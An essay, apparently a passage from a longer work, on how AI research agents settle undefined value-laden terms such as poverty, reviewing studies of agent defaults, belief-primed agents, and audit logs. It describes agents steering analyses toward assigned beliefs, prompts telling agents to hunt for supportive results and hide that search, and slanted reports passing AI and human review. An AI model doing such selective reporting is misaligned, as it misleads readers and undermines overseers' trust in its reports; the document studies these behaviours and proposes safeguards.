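If there is money to protect only two species, a program that ranks by score picks the two old relatives, which together represent 16 + 4 + 4 = 24 million years of evolution. A program that maximises the diversity of the set picks one species from each group, which gives 20 + 20 = 40 million. Frohn and Manson look for scores that keep this gap small in the worst case, and find that the well-known ones don't. This matters in practice because the EDGE of Existence programme, which supports endangered species with few close relatives, has used methods like these to allocate funding.

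Hill numbers can also serve as objectives, and *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity* (2026) describes maximising one for a fixed q. A planner choosing between sites A and B would choose differently at q = 0 and q = 1. But Leinster and Meckes proved that if planners could set the share of every species freely, q would not matter, because the same mix would be the most diverse at every q. In the pond, that mix is about 47% newts, with the rest split evenly between the two frogs.

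The similarities between species would still matter. Leinster and Meckes also show that, for some sets of similarities, the most diverse mix leaves out a species. A program designed to maximize diversity could therefore recommend letting a species disappear, unless somebody added a rule that every species must survive.

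## The definitions an AI researcher uses when none is given

AI researchers are often given a question without definitions of its terms. Suppose someone asks an agent whether a cash grant reduced poverty and improved well-being. The agent opens the survey file and finds spending per person, the national poverty line and a question about life satisfaction. It reports that 24% of households are below the line, against 30% without the grant, and that average satisfaction hardly changed. These findings depend on the agent's own decisions to count poor households instead of measuring how poor they are, and to treat life satisfaction as well-being.

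These judgments are default commitments, which are value commitments that an AI researcher acts on because the task left a definition open.

Acting on a value doesn't require endorsing it. A clerk who works out benefits by an official rule applies the view of need built into that rule, even if the clerk has never thought about that view or thinks it is stingy. In the same way, the finding about the grant depends on a view of what people are owed, whatever goes on inside the system that produced it. So we can ask which default commitments an AI system has without deciding whether it has values of its own.

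A default also differs from an instruction. If the prompt says to count a household as poor when it spends less than 100 a month per person, whoever wrote the prompt made the value judgment. An assigned persona, such as "You are an economist who thinks poverty means falling behind one's neighbours", supplies the value but leaves the agent to choose a measure. In practice, what looks like a default to the user may be an instruction from the developer, because developers often give their products standing instructions that users never see.

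### The argument

The case for worrying about default commitments goes like this:

1. The task names a thick concept, such as poverty, without defining it.
2. The agent can't measure the concept without a definition, and the possible definitions rest on different value judgments.
3. The agent picks a definition without asking anybody.
4. Whatever drives the pick, such as what earlier researchers measured, carries value judgments too.
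5. So the finding rests on a value judgment that nobody made for this study.

Many tasks don't use a thick concept, and careful clients define the ones they use. Some phrases also suggest a particular measure. An economist who asks about "extreme poverty" probably wants the World Bank's poverty line.

Different definitions sometimes give the same result. Where poverty dominance holds, an agent will rank two districts the same way whichever reasonable poverty line it picks, so the value judgment in that choice doesn't affect the ranking.

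An agent working unattended may have nobody to ask which definition to use, but it could still report results under several definitions or explain that the answer depends on what the question means.

The claim that the drivers carry values is stronger than the argument needs. If an agent picked a poverty line by rolling a die, the choice would not reflect any view about what people are owed, but it would still determine which households count as poor. The argument needs only that the chosen definition rests on a value judgment and that nobody chose it for that reason.

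### 150 agents and one dataset

The best evidence that AI agents choose their own measures, and that the choice can determine the result, comes from finance. Gao and Xiao gave 150 copies of Claude Code the same records of trades and prices from 2015 to 2024 for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of American shares. Of these agents, 100 ran Sonnet 4.6 and 50 ran Opus 4.6. Each worked alone and had to propose a measure for each of six hypotheses, briefly justify it, and estimate how much the measure had changed per year.

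The instructions defined some of the terms much more fully than others:

| What might have changed | What the instructions said about it | Middle half of the estimates, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted spread | Best price to buy at minus best price to sell at | −6.6 to −6.2 |
| Volatility | Size of price fluctuations within a trading day | 3.0 to 3.5 |
| Realized spread | Compares the trade price with the market price some time later | 2.3 to 7.6 |
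| Market efficiency | Efficient prices follow a random walk | −0.7 to 1.7 |
| Price impact | How much prices move in response to trading | −13.2 to −2.9 |
| Trading volume | Nothing | −4.6 to 6.1 |

Ninety agents measured trading volume in dollars and found that it grew about 6% a year. The other 60 measured it in shares and found that it fell about 5% a year. Both groups were right, because the price of a share rose a lot over the decade and people traded fewer shares for more money. Within each group the agents agreed almost perfectly, and the choice between dollars and shares accounted for 95% of the variation in the estimates.

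Market efficiency shows that a model can have firm habits. If prices follow a random walk, past returns don't help to predict future ones. One way to test this is autocorrelation, the correlation ρ_k between returns k periods apart, which should be 0. Another is the variance ratio, which compares the variance of returns over q periods with q times the variance over one period. It should be 1, and it combines several autocorrelations:

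VR(q) = 1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/q) ρ_k, with k running from 1 to q − 1.

A market can improve on one measure while getting worse on the other. Suppose that in one year ρ₁ is −0.05 and the other autocorrelations are 0, so VR(5) is 0.92. In a later year, ρ₁ is −0.06, ρ₂ is 0.08 and the rest are still 0. The market is now further from a random walk by the first autocorrelation, but VR(5) is exactly 1, as it would be for a random walk.

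All fifty Opus agents chose variance ratios, while 87 of the hundred Sonnet agents chose autocorrelation. Someone who ran only Opus might conclude that the question has one natural measure. Other defaults were much weaker. For trading volume, Sonnet agents split evenly between dollars and shares, and Opus agents chose dollars 80% of the time.

Agents can disagree even when given a definition, as they did on the realized spread. The instructions explained what it was, but not how long after a trade to measure it or how to average over trades. Most Sonnet agents counted every trade equally, and most Opus agents gave larger trades more weight. That choice accounted for only about 15% of the variation, so other details must have mattered too. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, went further and told agents exactly which quantity to estimate, in almost 5,000 runs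 on three datasets. On a question about television news and political views, some valid runs still gave positive estimates and others negative ones. Some prompts encouraged agents to look for support for the hypothesis, but on two of the datasets, results also differed considerably between models given the same prompt.

Most of Gao and Xiao's agents also gave up their original measures. After the first round, each agent saw the five reports that AI reviewers had rated highest. On trading volume, two of these used shares, two used dollars and one used the number of trades. Of the 90 agents that had started with dollars, 78 switched to shares, and of the 60 that had started with shares, 41 switched to dollars. Only 14 of the 150 kept their original measure. The instructions had asked for a reason for each measure, but most agents switched anyway, which fits the idea that an agent can act on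 a definition without endorsing it.

The experiment covers one fund in one part of finance, and Gao and Xiao say they don't know whether the pattern holds elsewhere. Trading volume also isn't a thick concept, because the choice between measuring it in dollars or shares doesn't depend on anyone's view of a good life. An open question about poverty leaves an agent at least as much freedom to choose a definition, but the existence of an official poverty line could make agents agree more than they did here.

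### What drives the pick

**Frequency in the literature.** Language models learn to predict text, so a measure that appears in most papers on a topic should come up often in what they write. Zampa offers indirect evidence that this affects AI research. The study compares the abstracts of papers from Project APE, the Zurich system that writes policy evaluations, with almost 1.7 million economics abstracts published since 2000. A program turns each abstract into a list of numbers such that texts on similar subjects get similar numbers. The score for literature support is then

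S_i = (1/100) Σ exp((s_ij − 1)/τ),

where the sum covers the 100 abstracts most similar to paper i, s_ij is the similarity between the two texts, and τ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. With τ at 0.1, an identical abstract adds 1 to the sum and one with a similarity of 0.8 adds only 0.14.

Among 928 AI papers, one standard deviation more support was associated with 45 more points (95% interval from 7 to 83) on the tournament's Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess. On the usual version of that scale, a lead of 45 points means winning about 56% of comparisons. For the 41 human papers, the increase was 11 points (interval from −34 to 56), so the data don't rule out the same slope for humans. Zampa thinks it more likely that agents write better papers where their training data are dense than that the judge prefers familiar topics.

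None of this measures which definitions the agents chose. But if it generalises, a system that keeps its highest-scoring papers will tend to keep papers on well-covered topics, and probably papers that use well-known measures.

How often each measure appears in the literature can't fully explain the models' choices. When human teams in an earlier study tested market efficiency on other data, 37% used autocorrelation and 63% used variance ratios. If the models had picked measures in proportion to their use in the literature, both should have landed near that split. Instead, Opus went to one extreme and Sonnet most of the way to the other.

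An agent that can't run a survey has to use answers to questions that other people chose. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, agents completed five papers in a row after a person had set only the general area. They chose societal and environmental questions that public data could answer, and tended to use a few well-documented resources. This was partly because their instructions told them to start from a technology. For the grant, if the data file has a question on life satisfaction but none on whether people can get to a clinic, the agent will probably treat well-being as satisfaction.

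**Convenience.** Leonelli and Mussgnug's *Convenience AI* describes how convenience can determine what researchers measure. Machine-learning models that estimate poverty from satellite images or phone records predict assets better than they predict income, consumption or multidimensional poverty. Largely for that reason, most of them predict the wealth index of the Demographic and Health Surveys, a programme of household surveys in poorer countries. The index favours a view of poverty as a lack of possessions. Leonelli and Mussgnug worry that people who adopt a tool to save effort have little reason to question it. They are writing about models that people built, but an LLM agent is probably also inclined to choose the convenient measure, since a ready-made index takes one line of code and a new measure of capabilities takes many.

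After a model learns to predict text, developers train it further by rewarding some kinds of answer over others. This post-training could push a model towards one "standard" method. Gao and Xiao argue that this would be a mistake for research models. In their view, the variation between runs reflects real disagreement that the models learned from the literature, and a model that always chose the same measure would look reliable while hiding that disagreement. Post-training might explain why Opus never varied on market efficiency, but their experiment can't separate its effect from that of differences in the two models' pretraining text.

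### When doctors disagree

The finance experiment mostly tested measures, whereas *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) mostly tested values. It introduced VALUEPRISM, a set of 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two recommendations that are both medically reasonable but serve different values. In one dilemma, a doctor has to decide whether to hold a patient against their will in a psychiatric emergency. The values are autonomy, beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice, which come from a standard framework in medical ethics.

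Twelve models answered each case ten times, and 25 physicians in the United States answered each case once. Chandak and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

where p is the share of answers that favour the first recommendation. H is 0 if all the answers agree and 1 if they split evenly. The physicians' median was 0.855, which is what a split of 18 to 7 gives. For 11 of the 12 models the median was 0, so they gave the same recommendation all ten times in more than half of the cases. The models also didn't waver more on the cases that divided the physicians.

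This comparison makes the models look odder than they are, because ten answers from one model are more like ten answers from one doctor, who would probably be consistent too. But 25 patients who consulted the same model would mostly hear the same recommendation, instead of the range of advice they would hear from 25 doctors.

To find out which values the choices favoured, Chandak and colleagues scored each recommendation on each value as +1 (promotes it), 0 or −1 (violates it). They then fitted

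log(p / (1 − p)) = Σ w_v Δ_v,

where Δ_v is the first recommendation's score on value v minus the second's, and w_v is the weight that the model or physician seems to give that value. After converting the weights into shares that add up to 100%, they found that autonomy had 44% for the physicians as a group. For GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro it had between 6% and 13%. The other eight models were within the range of the individual physicians, and the models differed from one another about as much as the physicians did.

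The exact weights are uncertain. When other physicians rescored the recommendations, they agreed with the original scores 70% of the time, and the full ranking of the four values stayed the same for only two of the 12 models. The finding that certain models were far from the physicians held up better.

The prompt asked the models to answer as an experienced physician but didn't tell them how to weigh autonomy against safety. Each model weighed them anyway, usually in the same way. When Chandak and colleagues removed the instruction to choose, about 99% of responses still recommended one of the two options. This is the closest thing to evidence that models settle a value question without returning it to the user. It may overstate the tendency, because the researchers wrote the cases to make deferring difficult, and an agent with a dataset and a report to write has more room to present alternatives.

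VALUEPRISM also tests models' choices without asking them what health is or how to measure it. A model could weigh autonomy the same way every time and still switch between measures of health from run to run, just as Sonnet agents split evenly on how to measure trading volume.

### Don't human assistants do the same?

Human researchers have defaults too. A professor who asks a student to check whether poverty fell will probably get a headcount at the official poverty line, and the student may never mention that there were other options. Human experts also disagree about open questions, such as whether markets are efficient.

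AI researchers' defaults could be more alike than those of human researchers. Students learn from different teachers, so their defaults partly cancel out across a field. If fifty papers use the same measure because the same model wrote them, they are no better evidence for that measure than one paper.

The evidence on this is mixed. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) repeated a study in which 73 human teams had used the same data to test whether immigration reduces support for social policy. They ran Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, 20 times each. Codex tried about as many statistical models per run as the human teams did, and Claude Code tried nearly three times as many. The agents' estimates were mostly close to the human ones, and each agent concluded that the hypothesis was true in at most 15% of its runs, compared with 11% of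 the teams. On this question, the agents' defaults made little difference to the conclusion.

But the agents varied less than people in some of their choices. The statistical models that Codex ran had a median similarity to one another of 0.70, on a scale where 1 means identical choices, compared with about 0.45 for both Claude Code and the human teams. Both agents also rarely used the wider samples of countries. Only 5% of Codex runs and 10% of Claude Code runs included Eastern Europe, against 25% of the human teams. On the combined measure of support for social policy, both agents differed from the human teams in the same direction. Alizadeh and colleagues suspect that both built the measure from a more uniform set of survey questions, while the human teams followed various theories. Support for social policy isn't clearly a thick concept, but a shared default definition of a thick concept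 would produce the same kind of pattern.

The other objection is that conventions reflect past debate. An agent that uses today's DALYs benefits from the arguments over age weights and discounting, and would probably do worse if it made up its own version. This is a good reason to prefer a convention to an improvised measure.

The wide use of a definition gives only limited reason to think it suits the study at hand. The T-score for osteoporosis is meant for predicting fractures, and a researcher who wants to know which 80-year-olds are ageing unusually fast needs a different comparison. A language model has probably read more about such debates than most research assistants and could explain them if asked. But without being told the purpose of the study, neither the model nor a human assistant can tell which definition fits. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) similarly argues that AI can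 draft the rules for scoring a concept but can't tell a researcher which version answers the question.

Some of an AI researcher's defaults aren't conventions in the field. The immigration data include both the stock of immigrants living in a country and the flow of new arrivals. Claude Code's main analysis put both into one regression, while Codex and the human teams entered them separately. None of the 342 models from the 20 human teams in the comparison used both together as the main measure. Claude Code's reason was that each estimate then holds the other measure constant. That may be a good statistical reason, but it didn't come from debate among researchers who had worked on this question.

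### No direct test in health or poverty research

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that gives AI agents a question about health or poverty, leaves the key word undefined, and records which definitions they choose. The claim that AI researchers act on default commitments in these fields is therefore an inference from finance, medical dilemmas and field conventions.

One study comes close in health. Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, took 20 published papers based on SEER, a large US cancer registry. They gave two agents each paper's research question and the data, and let them choose the methods. Of the 40 reports, 39 were comparable with the original paper, and none contradicted its central conclusion. A language model made that judgment, and the agents may have known some of these papers, several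 of which are very widely cited.

The agreement is encouraging, but the registry already records the site and type of each tumour, so the agents didn't have to decide what cancer is. Choosing different codes could still change a result. One paper had found no significant improvement in deaths from bone sarcoma since the 1990s. When an agent replaced the registry's category for bones and joints with a list of site codes, the change added 3,974 records, and the improvement became significant. A doctor on the research team judged that the new definition was probably worse, because it changed which patients the study was about.

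In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), agents studying the effects of coffee had to choose a health outcome themselves. However, the researchers had first given them opposite opinions about coffee, so the results reflect the assigned personas rather than the agents' defaults.

A direct test of which definition agents choose would be cheap, since Gao and Xiao's whole experiment cost $1,558. Researchers could give a few hundred agents the survey from the grant districts, ask only whether poverty fell, and record each agent's definition, whether it tried others, and whether it pointed out that the question was open. Running several models would show how much the default depends on the model. Deleting the official poverty line from the file for half of the agents would show how much it depends on the data, because an agent that still used the official line would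 have had to remember it or look it up. Telling some agents that the government wants to help the very poorest would show whether they switch from reporting a headcount to measuring how far people are below the line.

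## How a stated finding can hide a value commitment

Suppose an agent counts households as poor if they spend less than 100 a month per person, and finds that the grant reduced poverty by six percentage points. Readers who would have drawn the line elsewhere need to know about that choice. There are at least four ways in which they might not find out:

| What happens | Example | What would reveal the choice |
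|---|---|---|
| The report never states the definition | "Poverty fell by six points", with no mention of a poverty line | The code, if the author published it |
| The definition is in the methods section but missing from the headline | "Grant cuts poverty", above a paper with the line on page 14 | Reading the whole paper |
| The researcher chose the definition after trying others | A paper that explains its line fully but leaves out that poverty didn't fall at 60% of the median | A record of the analyses that the researcher dropped |
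| A neutral label covers an evaluative choice | "The share of low-asset households fell", with the exact formula | Asking why these assets and this cut-off matter |

The value commitments in the bottom two rows are harder to notice because the report can be accurate and complete about the analysis it presents. When a label is neutral, readers may have every detail and still not realise that somebody made a value judgment.

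A value commitment can stay hidden without anyone intending to deceive. Someone who thinks poverty simply means being below the official line sees no need to define it. Short headlines leave little room for definitions. People usually inherit neutral labels from their field. A researcher who finds that poverty rose on a relative definition may look for a problem with that definition, find a real one, and switch in good faith. The same researcher might not have looked if poverty had fallen.

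### Descriptive masquerade

Rowan Bell (2024), in ‘Just The Facts’, uses the term "descriptive masquerade" for thick concepts that people treat as purely descriptive. Bell's main example is obesity, a word doctors and scientists use as a plain medical description. But Bell cites research in which doctors who specialise in treating obesity associated it with being lazy, worthless and stupid. Doctors also regularly assume, without evidence, that a patient they describe as obese eats badly, doesn't exercise and has high blood pressure. Some patients get the wrong diagnosis as a result.

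A value commitment can pass as a finding partly because the description is accurate. People can apply "obese" correctly, so the concept seems useful, and the evaluation comes with it although nobody has stated or defended it. Bell thinks scientific concepts are especially suited to hiding evaluations because so many people accept the value-free ideal. Anyone who objects to the evaluation can expect to be told that it's just science. The doctors in Bell's account seem to believe that they are only describing their patients, so they aren't lying.

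Bell is mainly concerned with evaluations that don't fit the facts, as when people take a high BMI for a sign of moral weakness. "Poverty" is different, because most people rightly think it's bad to be poor. A report on poverty tends to hide the judgment behind the poverty line instead. "Obesity" can hide both kinds of judgment: the view of risk behind the cut-off at 30, and the contempt that some people attach to the word. Publishing the cut-off lets readers dispute it but does nothing about the contempt. A sceptic could add that changing the word might not help either, because people who despise fat people would soon attach the same contempt to "BMI over 30".

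### Normative smuggling

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) apply Bell's idea to language models in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*. They call it normative smuggling when a model's criteria replace the user's own reasons and the answer looks neutral or inevitable. Suppose a manager gives a model a stack of CVs and asks who is the most qualified. "Qualified" could mean productive, good at leading people or likely to fit into the team. The model may name a candidate based on one of these meanings without mentioning the others, and the manager then believes the assessment was objective.

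Normative smuggling is one of several risks that they trace to "ambiguity collapse", in which a model gives a single reading of a term that has several legitimate ones. They use "ambiguity" broadly, to include vagueness. An agent studying the grant faces both, because it must decide what poverty is and where to set the cutoff, and it can settle both questions with one line of code.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues give an example from a US court. Judge Kevin Newsom had to decide an insurance dispute that depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as landscaping, and he asked ChatGPT what the word ordinarily means. The model answered yes to some prompts and no to others, with a tidy explanation. Only someone who asked several times could tell from the answers that the question was open. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think agreement between answers may be more troubling, because it makes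 one reading look uniquely correct. The 50 Opus agents that all chose the same measure of market efficiency would be an example.

Their paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often models choose a meaning for an ambiguous term without saying so. They grant that people and institutions do this all the time, and that a model often has to pick one reading to be useful, but they give three reasons why models may still be worse.

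One reason is scale. Models are cheap and always available, so people ask them a huge range of questions, and any tendency to favour one reading affects all the answers. This is a good reason where a model's habits are uniform, but a weaker one where the same model gives different answers on different runs, as Sonnet did on trading volume. Scale also makes improvement easier, because a developer who trained a model to state its definitions would improve millions of reports at once, which nobody can do for human researchers.

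They also tentatively suggest that people treat another person's answer as something to think about and a model's answer as final. This may be true of chatbots, which reply in confident prose to someone who wants a quick answer. It is less clear that it applies to research, since readers of a newspaper story about poverty usually treat the figure as settled, whether a person or a model calculated it.

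Their remaining reason is that institutions settle meanings through recognisable procedures, with named authors whom others can challenge. For example, anyone who dislikes the new definition of obesity can read the commission's reasons and publish a reply, as the Endocrine Society's appraisers did. This is probably the strongest reason, but it compares models with institutions rather than with ordinary researchers. A graduate student who picks a well-being question from a survey file follows no such procedure. An agent that uses and cites the World Bank's poverty line also gives readers a procedure to examine. The argument applies best to an agent that builds its own index, because no institution has defended the definition and the person who publishes the report may not know that there was anything to defend.

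### Opposite conclusions that pass review

The study in which agents received opposite opinions about coffee shows how hard it is to detect a choice that somebody made after trying others. Miao and colleagues picked four questions on which human researchers have disagreed:

| Question | Data | Opposing beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Does immigration affect support for the welfare state? | International surveys of about 152,000 people, 1985 to 2016 | For or against immigration |
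| Does coffee affect health? | NHANES, the US health survey, adults only, 2013 to 2023 | For or against coffee |
| Does social media affect teenagers' mental health? | About 51,000 US high school students, 2019 to 2023 | Convinced or sceptical that there is an effect |
| Does the ratio of two groups of gut bacteria affect BMI? | 5,912 people in the American Gut Project | Convinced or sceptical that there is an effect |

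Each agent ran on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. Its prompt described a belief in one short paragraph and asked for a rigorous analysis, without telling it to find a particular result. Each agent worked in ten rounds and fitted ten statistical models per round, varying things such as the outcome, the sample and the control variables. It could see all its earlier results, and it then chose one of its 100 models as its main finding. With 20 agents for each belief on each question, this produced 160 reports. One run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

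On all four questions, the agents' findings leaned towards the beliefs in their prompts. Pro-coffee agents, for example, reported more positive effects on health than anti-coffee agents. On immigration, the two groups tended to report effects in opposite directions. Miao and colleagues also shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real link with attitudes to welfare. The gap between the two groups then shrank from 0.020 to 0.008 but didn't disappear.

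The agents' logs show that agents with opposing beliefs got nearly the same results in the first round. The gap opened as they tried new models, and the final choice widened it. In one case, two agents with opposite views of immigration found almost the same negative association between immigration and support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent accepted this result. The pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries were distorting it and adjusted for them. Either response is reasonable, and a statistician might make the same adjustment without caring about immigration.

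The agents' results diverged partly because some analyses measured immigration by the share of residents born abroad and others by new arrivals. Those that used the share of residents mostly found negative effects, while those that used arrivals tended to find positive ones. The odds of using arrivals were about twice as high for analyses by pro-immigration agents as for those by anti-immigration agents. Both measures are legitimate, so a final report could state its measure openly and still leave readers unaware that the other tends to give the opposite answer.

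Definitions don't explain the whole gap, however. In a separate test on the immigration question, Miao and colleagues told every agent to estimate the effect of the same measure, the share of residents born abroad, on the same combined score for welfare support. The gap persisted. The agents could still choose the countries, years, control variables and statistical method. So the beliefs still influenced the results, which impartial testing is supposed to prevent.

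Reviewers passed most of the reports. An AI reviewer (GPT-5.4, running on Codex) passed 137 of the 160 (86%), and its pass rates for opposing beliefs didn't differ significantly. Miao and colleagues then gave a sample of 40 reports to people with PhD-level training in statistics or a related field. Three people judged each report without knowing that an AI had written it, and a majority of the three passed 31 of the 40 (78%). The human reviewers often disagreed with one another, and the AI reviewer's verdict matched their majority on 28 reports.

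These pass rates show that the reports had few obvious errors, but not that the choices were neutral. Reviewers were instructed to look for serious errors and not to count a different defensible measure as a mistake. They also saw only a summary of the final model. A referee of an ordinary paper is in much the same position. Each choice in a model can be defensible even if selecting that model from 100 was not, and the summary doesn't show that any selection took place.

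### The comparison with human researchers

Miao and colleagues compared the agents with 42 human teams that had analysed the same immigration data. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) describes the human study, in which 158 researchers in 71 teams gave their views on immigration policy before they began. Teams on the pro-immigration side tended to find more positive effects of immigration on support for welfare. The average gap between the two sides was 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points of support for each extra percentage point in the immigrant share. The agents' gap was 0.020, about 72% as large.

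The human figure is in dispute. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the results but traced the ideological gap to a coding error that had in effect excluded 80 data points from four teams. Those data points contradicted the hypothesis, and with them included the gap was no longer statistically significant. Borjas and Breznau have published a reply arguing that the critics' own checks lack robustness. If the critics are right, the 72% may come from comparing the agents with a human gap that doesn't exist. The differences among the agents would remain, because they don't depend on the human data.

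In *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, an earlier version of the human study, Borjas and Breznau found that teams with strong views for or against immigration used methods that other participants rated lower. The AI reviewer found no such difference between agents with opposing beliefs. The review processes differed, but the comparison suggests that an agent's slanted analysis may be harder to recognise by its quality than a person's.

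### Does a stated belief always matter?

Two other studies found much weaker effects of belief alone. Bertran and colleagues gave agents one of three hypotheses to test: that football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, that AI help makes programmers slower, or that people who watch more television news have policy views that fit their ideology more closely. They used four models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3) and five prompts. One prompt was neutral, one conveyed an expectation that the hypothesis was false, and one conveyed an expectation that it was true. The other two instructed the agent to search for the analysis that most strongly supported the hypothesis, and the more extreme one also instructed it not to mention the search in its report.

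An AI auditor read the full record of each run and passed 3,303 of 4,946, or 67%. Results differed modestly among the prompts that expressed only an expectation, but the prompts that asked for a search had a large effect. The share of runs that judged the hypothesis supported differed between the sceptical prompt and the extreme search prompt by 34 percentage points on the television question and 66 on the programming question.

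Alizadeh and colleagues tested the effect of a stated belief, using the same immigration question as Miao and colleagues. Their prompt began by describing a social scientist who believes that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and who wants tougher immigration laws. The average estimate hardly changed, going from −0.008 to −0.007 for both Claude Code and Codex. Out of 20 runs, the number in which the hypothesis was judged supported rose from two to five for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex, which could easily be chance.

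The prompts and the task may explain why the beliefs affected Miao and colleagues' agents so much more. The prompts included the sentence "Recall your perspective on this research question" in every round. The prompts about immigration also told the agents to trust their own judgment about which findings were credible, and every agent had to choose one result from 100. An agent that reads its belief once and doesn't have to pick a single result may have fewer occasions to act on it. This is a guess, because the studies also used different models, but it fits Bertran and colleagues' finding that searching for a result does more damage than expecting one.

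Alizadeh and colleagues also instructed the agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates stayed almost the same, but it declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2. Codex's count rose only from 3 to 5.

Most of the change in Claude Code came from leaving out a rule for what would count as support. Some of its plans had set such a rule in advance, for example negative and significant effects on at least four of six survey items. Under the instruction to search, 12 of the 20 plans had no rule, and Claude Code concluded that the hypothesis was supported in at least ten of those 12 runs. It reached that conclusion in only two of the nine ordinary runs without a rule.

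"Supported" needs a definition as much as "poverty" does. A rule for when to use it reflects a judgment about how much evidence is enough, which is the problem of inductive risk again. Someone who read only the headlines of the 20 runs would have thought the evidence had changed, even though the tables were almost the same.

### What the logs can reveal

AI arguably makes such choices easier to find. A human researcher who tries three definitions of poverty rarely records the two left out of the paper. An agent can save every model it fits, along with the code and its stated reasons. Miao and colleagues could follow the gap between their agents round by round only because they had these records, whereas studies of human teams normally have just the final reports.

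Reading the record also seems to make reviewers stricter about selection. Bertran and colleagues' auditor, which saw everything an agent had done, rejected 53% and 57% of runs under the two search prompts, compared with 21% to 23% under the others. Among the runs that passed, the difference in conclusions between prompts was smaller but didn't disappear.

Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, shows how to build record-keeping into the research. The researcher writes down the task and fixes a program that scores each attempt. The agent may edit only one file, and a log records every attempt, whether the agent kept it, discarded it or crashed. Shin applied this to combining 23 forecasts of economic growth in the euro area, with 661 attempts across three runs.

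The agent was instructed to improve one particular method without combining it with others, but was also encouraged to try more radical approaches if progress stalled. Each run began with the prescribed method and drifted away from it as improvements became harder to find. One run ended up ranking the forecasters and correcting their biases, which was a different method. The drift wouldn't have been visible in the final scores, but the log showed when it began and in what direction. Shin then scored the winning methods on data from after the search period. Two still beat the standard benchmarks, and the third did worse than a simple average of the forecasts.

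An agent that is supposed to measure poverty could drift in the same way, from the definition in its instructions to one that gives a clearer result, and a log would show this too. But a log records only the options the agent tried, so it helps much less when the agent never considers an alternative, as often happens with defaults. If the agent takes the official poverty line from the file and fits one model, the log is short and clean, and the value commitment is just as hidden. The same is true when the agent copies a neutral label from a dataset.

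Logs are useful only if somebody publishes and reads them. A person who wants a particular answer can run an agent 20 times and release the log of one run. Bertran and colleagues therefore want researchers to disclose their exact prompts along with their code and data, and to report many analyses instead of one. An agent's stated reasons also need some caution, since the reason it gives for choosing a measure may not be what led to the choice.

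### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose a number that shows how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could reasonably have done. A p-value keeps the analysis fixed and asks how often new data would give a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect. Their m-value (m for "multiverse") keeps the data fixed and asks how often a different analysis would. For a reported result t, it is

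m = 2 × min{Pr(T ≤ t), Pr(T ≥ t)},

where T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from a declared set of plausible ones. If 25 of 1,000 plausible analyses give a result as low as the reported one or lower, m is 2 × 0.025 = 0.05. The factor of 2 allows for results that are extreme in the other direction, as in a two-sided p-value. If a researcher picked an analysis from the set at random, every value of m between 0 and 1 would be equally likely, so about 5% of innocent reports also have an m-value below 0.05.

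To get a set of plausible analyses of the immigration question, they ran agents with pro-immigration, anti-immigration and neutral prompts and kept the 4,392 analyses that passed review, at a cost of about $100. Of these, 71% gave a negative effect. The middle 95% of the estimates spanned a range about 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis, so the choice of analysis added more uncertainty here than the survey's limited size did.

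They then calculated m-values for 897 analyses that the human teams had reported, and 13.5% were below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected from random choice. Among the statistically significant human results, 40% had m-values below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents' significant results. Miao and colleagues see this as a sign of selective reporting. It could also mean that people had ideas the agents didn't, since about a fifth of the human analyses used kinds of statistical model that never appeared in the agents' set. When they rebuilt the set with Codex, it agreed with the original on 93% of the decisions about whether a human result's m-value was below 0.05. That makes it less likely that the m-values depend on one particular model, though both models could miss the same things.

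The m-value can't tell anyone which definition is right, because it depends on how often each definition appears in the set. Take the grant again. With a line of 100 a month, poverty fell by six points, and with a line at 60% of the median it rose by half a point. Suppose a researcher reports the rise. Assume that the set contains 200 analyses, that every analysis with the fixed line finds a fall, and that half of those with the relative line find a rise of at least half a point:

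| Analyses that use the relative line | Analyses with a rise of at least half a point | m-value of the reported rise |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 200 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 20 of 200 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 100 of 200 | 50 | 0.50 |

The researcher's work is the same in every row, but the result looks like an outlier if agents seldom think of relative poverty and like an ordinary finding if they often do. How often agents choose a definition depends on things like the literature and convenience, and has little to do with whether people are owed a place in the ordinary life of their society. A measure of capabilities might get a very small m-value because hardly any agent would construct it.

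The two definitions also refer to different quantities, so the spread between their results isn't uncertainty about a single quantity. Calculating a separate m-value for each definition would make more sense. Among analyses that use the relative line, a small m-value would suggest that the researcher had picked an unusual sample or set of controls, and people who disagree about what poverty is could accept that criticism.

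## What would make mixed claims objective

An agent's log may show which poverty line it used, but that gives the families in the grant districts no reason to accept the line. They would have a reason if people like them had helped to choose it, or if poverty fell whichever line the agent used. Alexandrova bases an account of objectivity for mixed claims on these two ideas.

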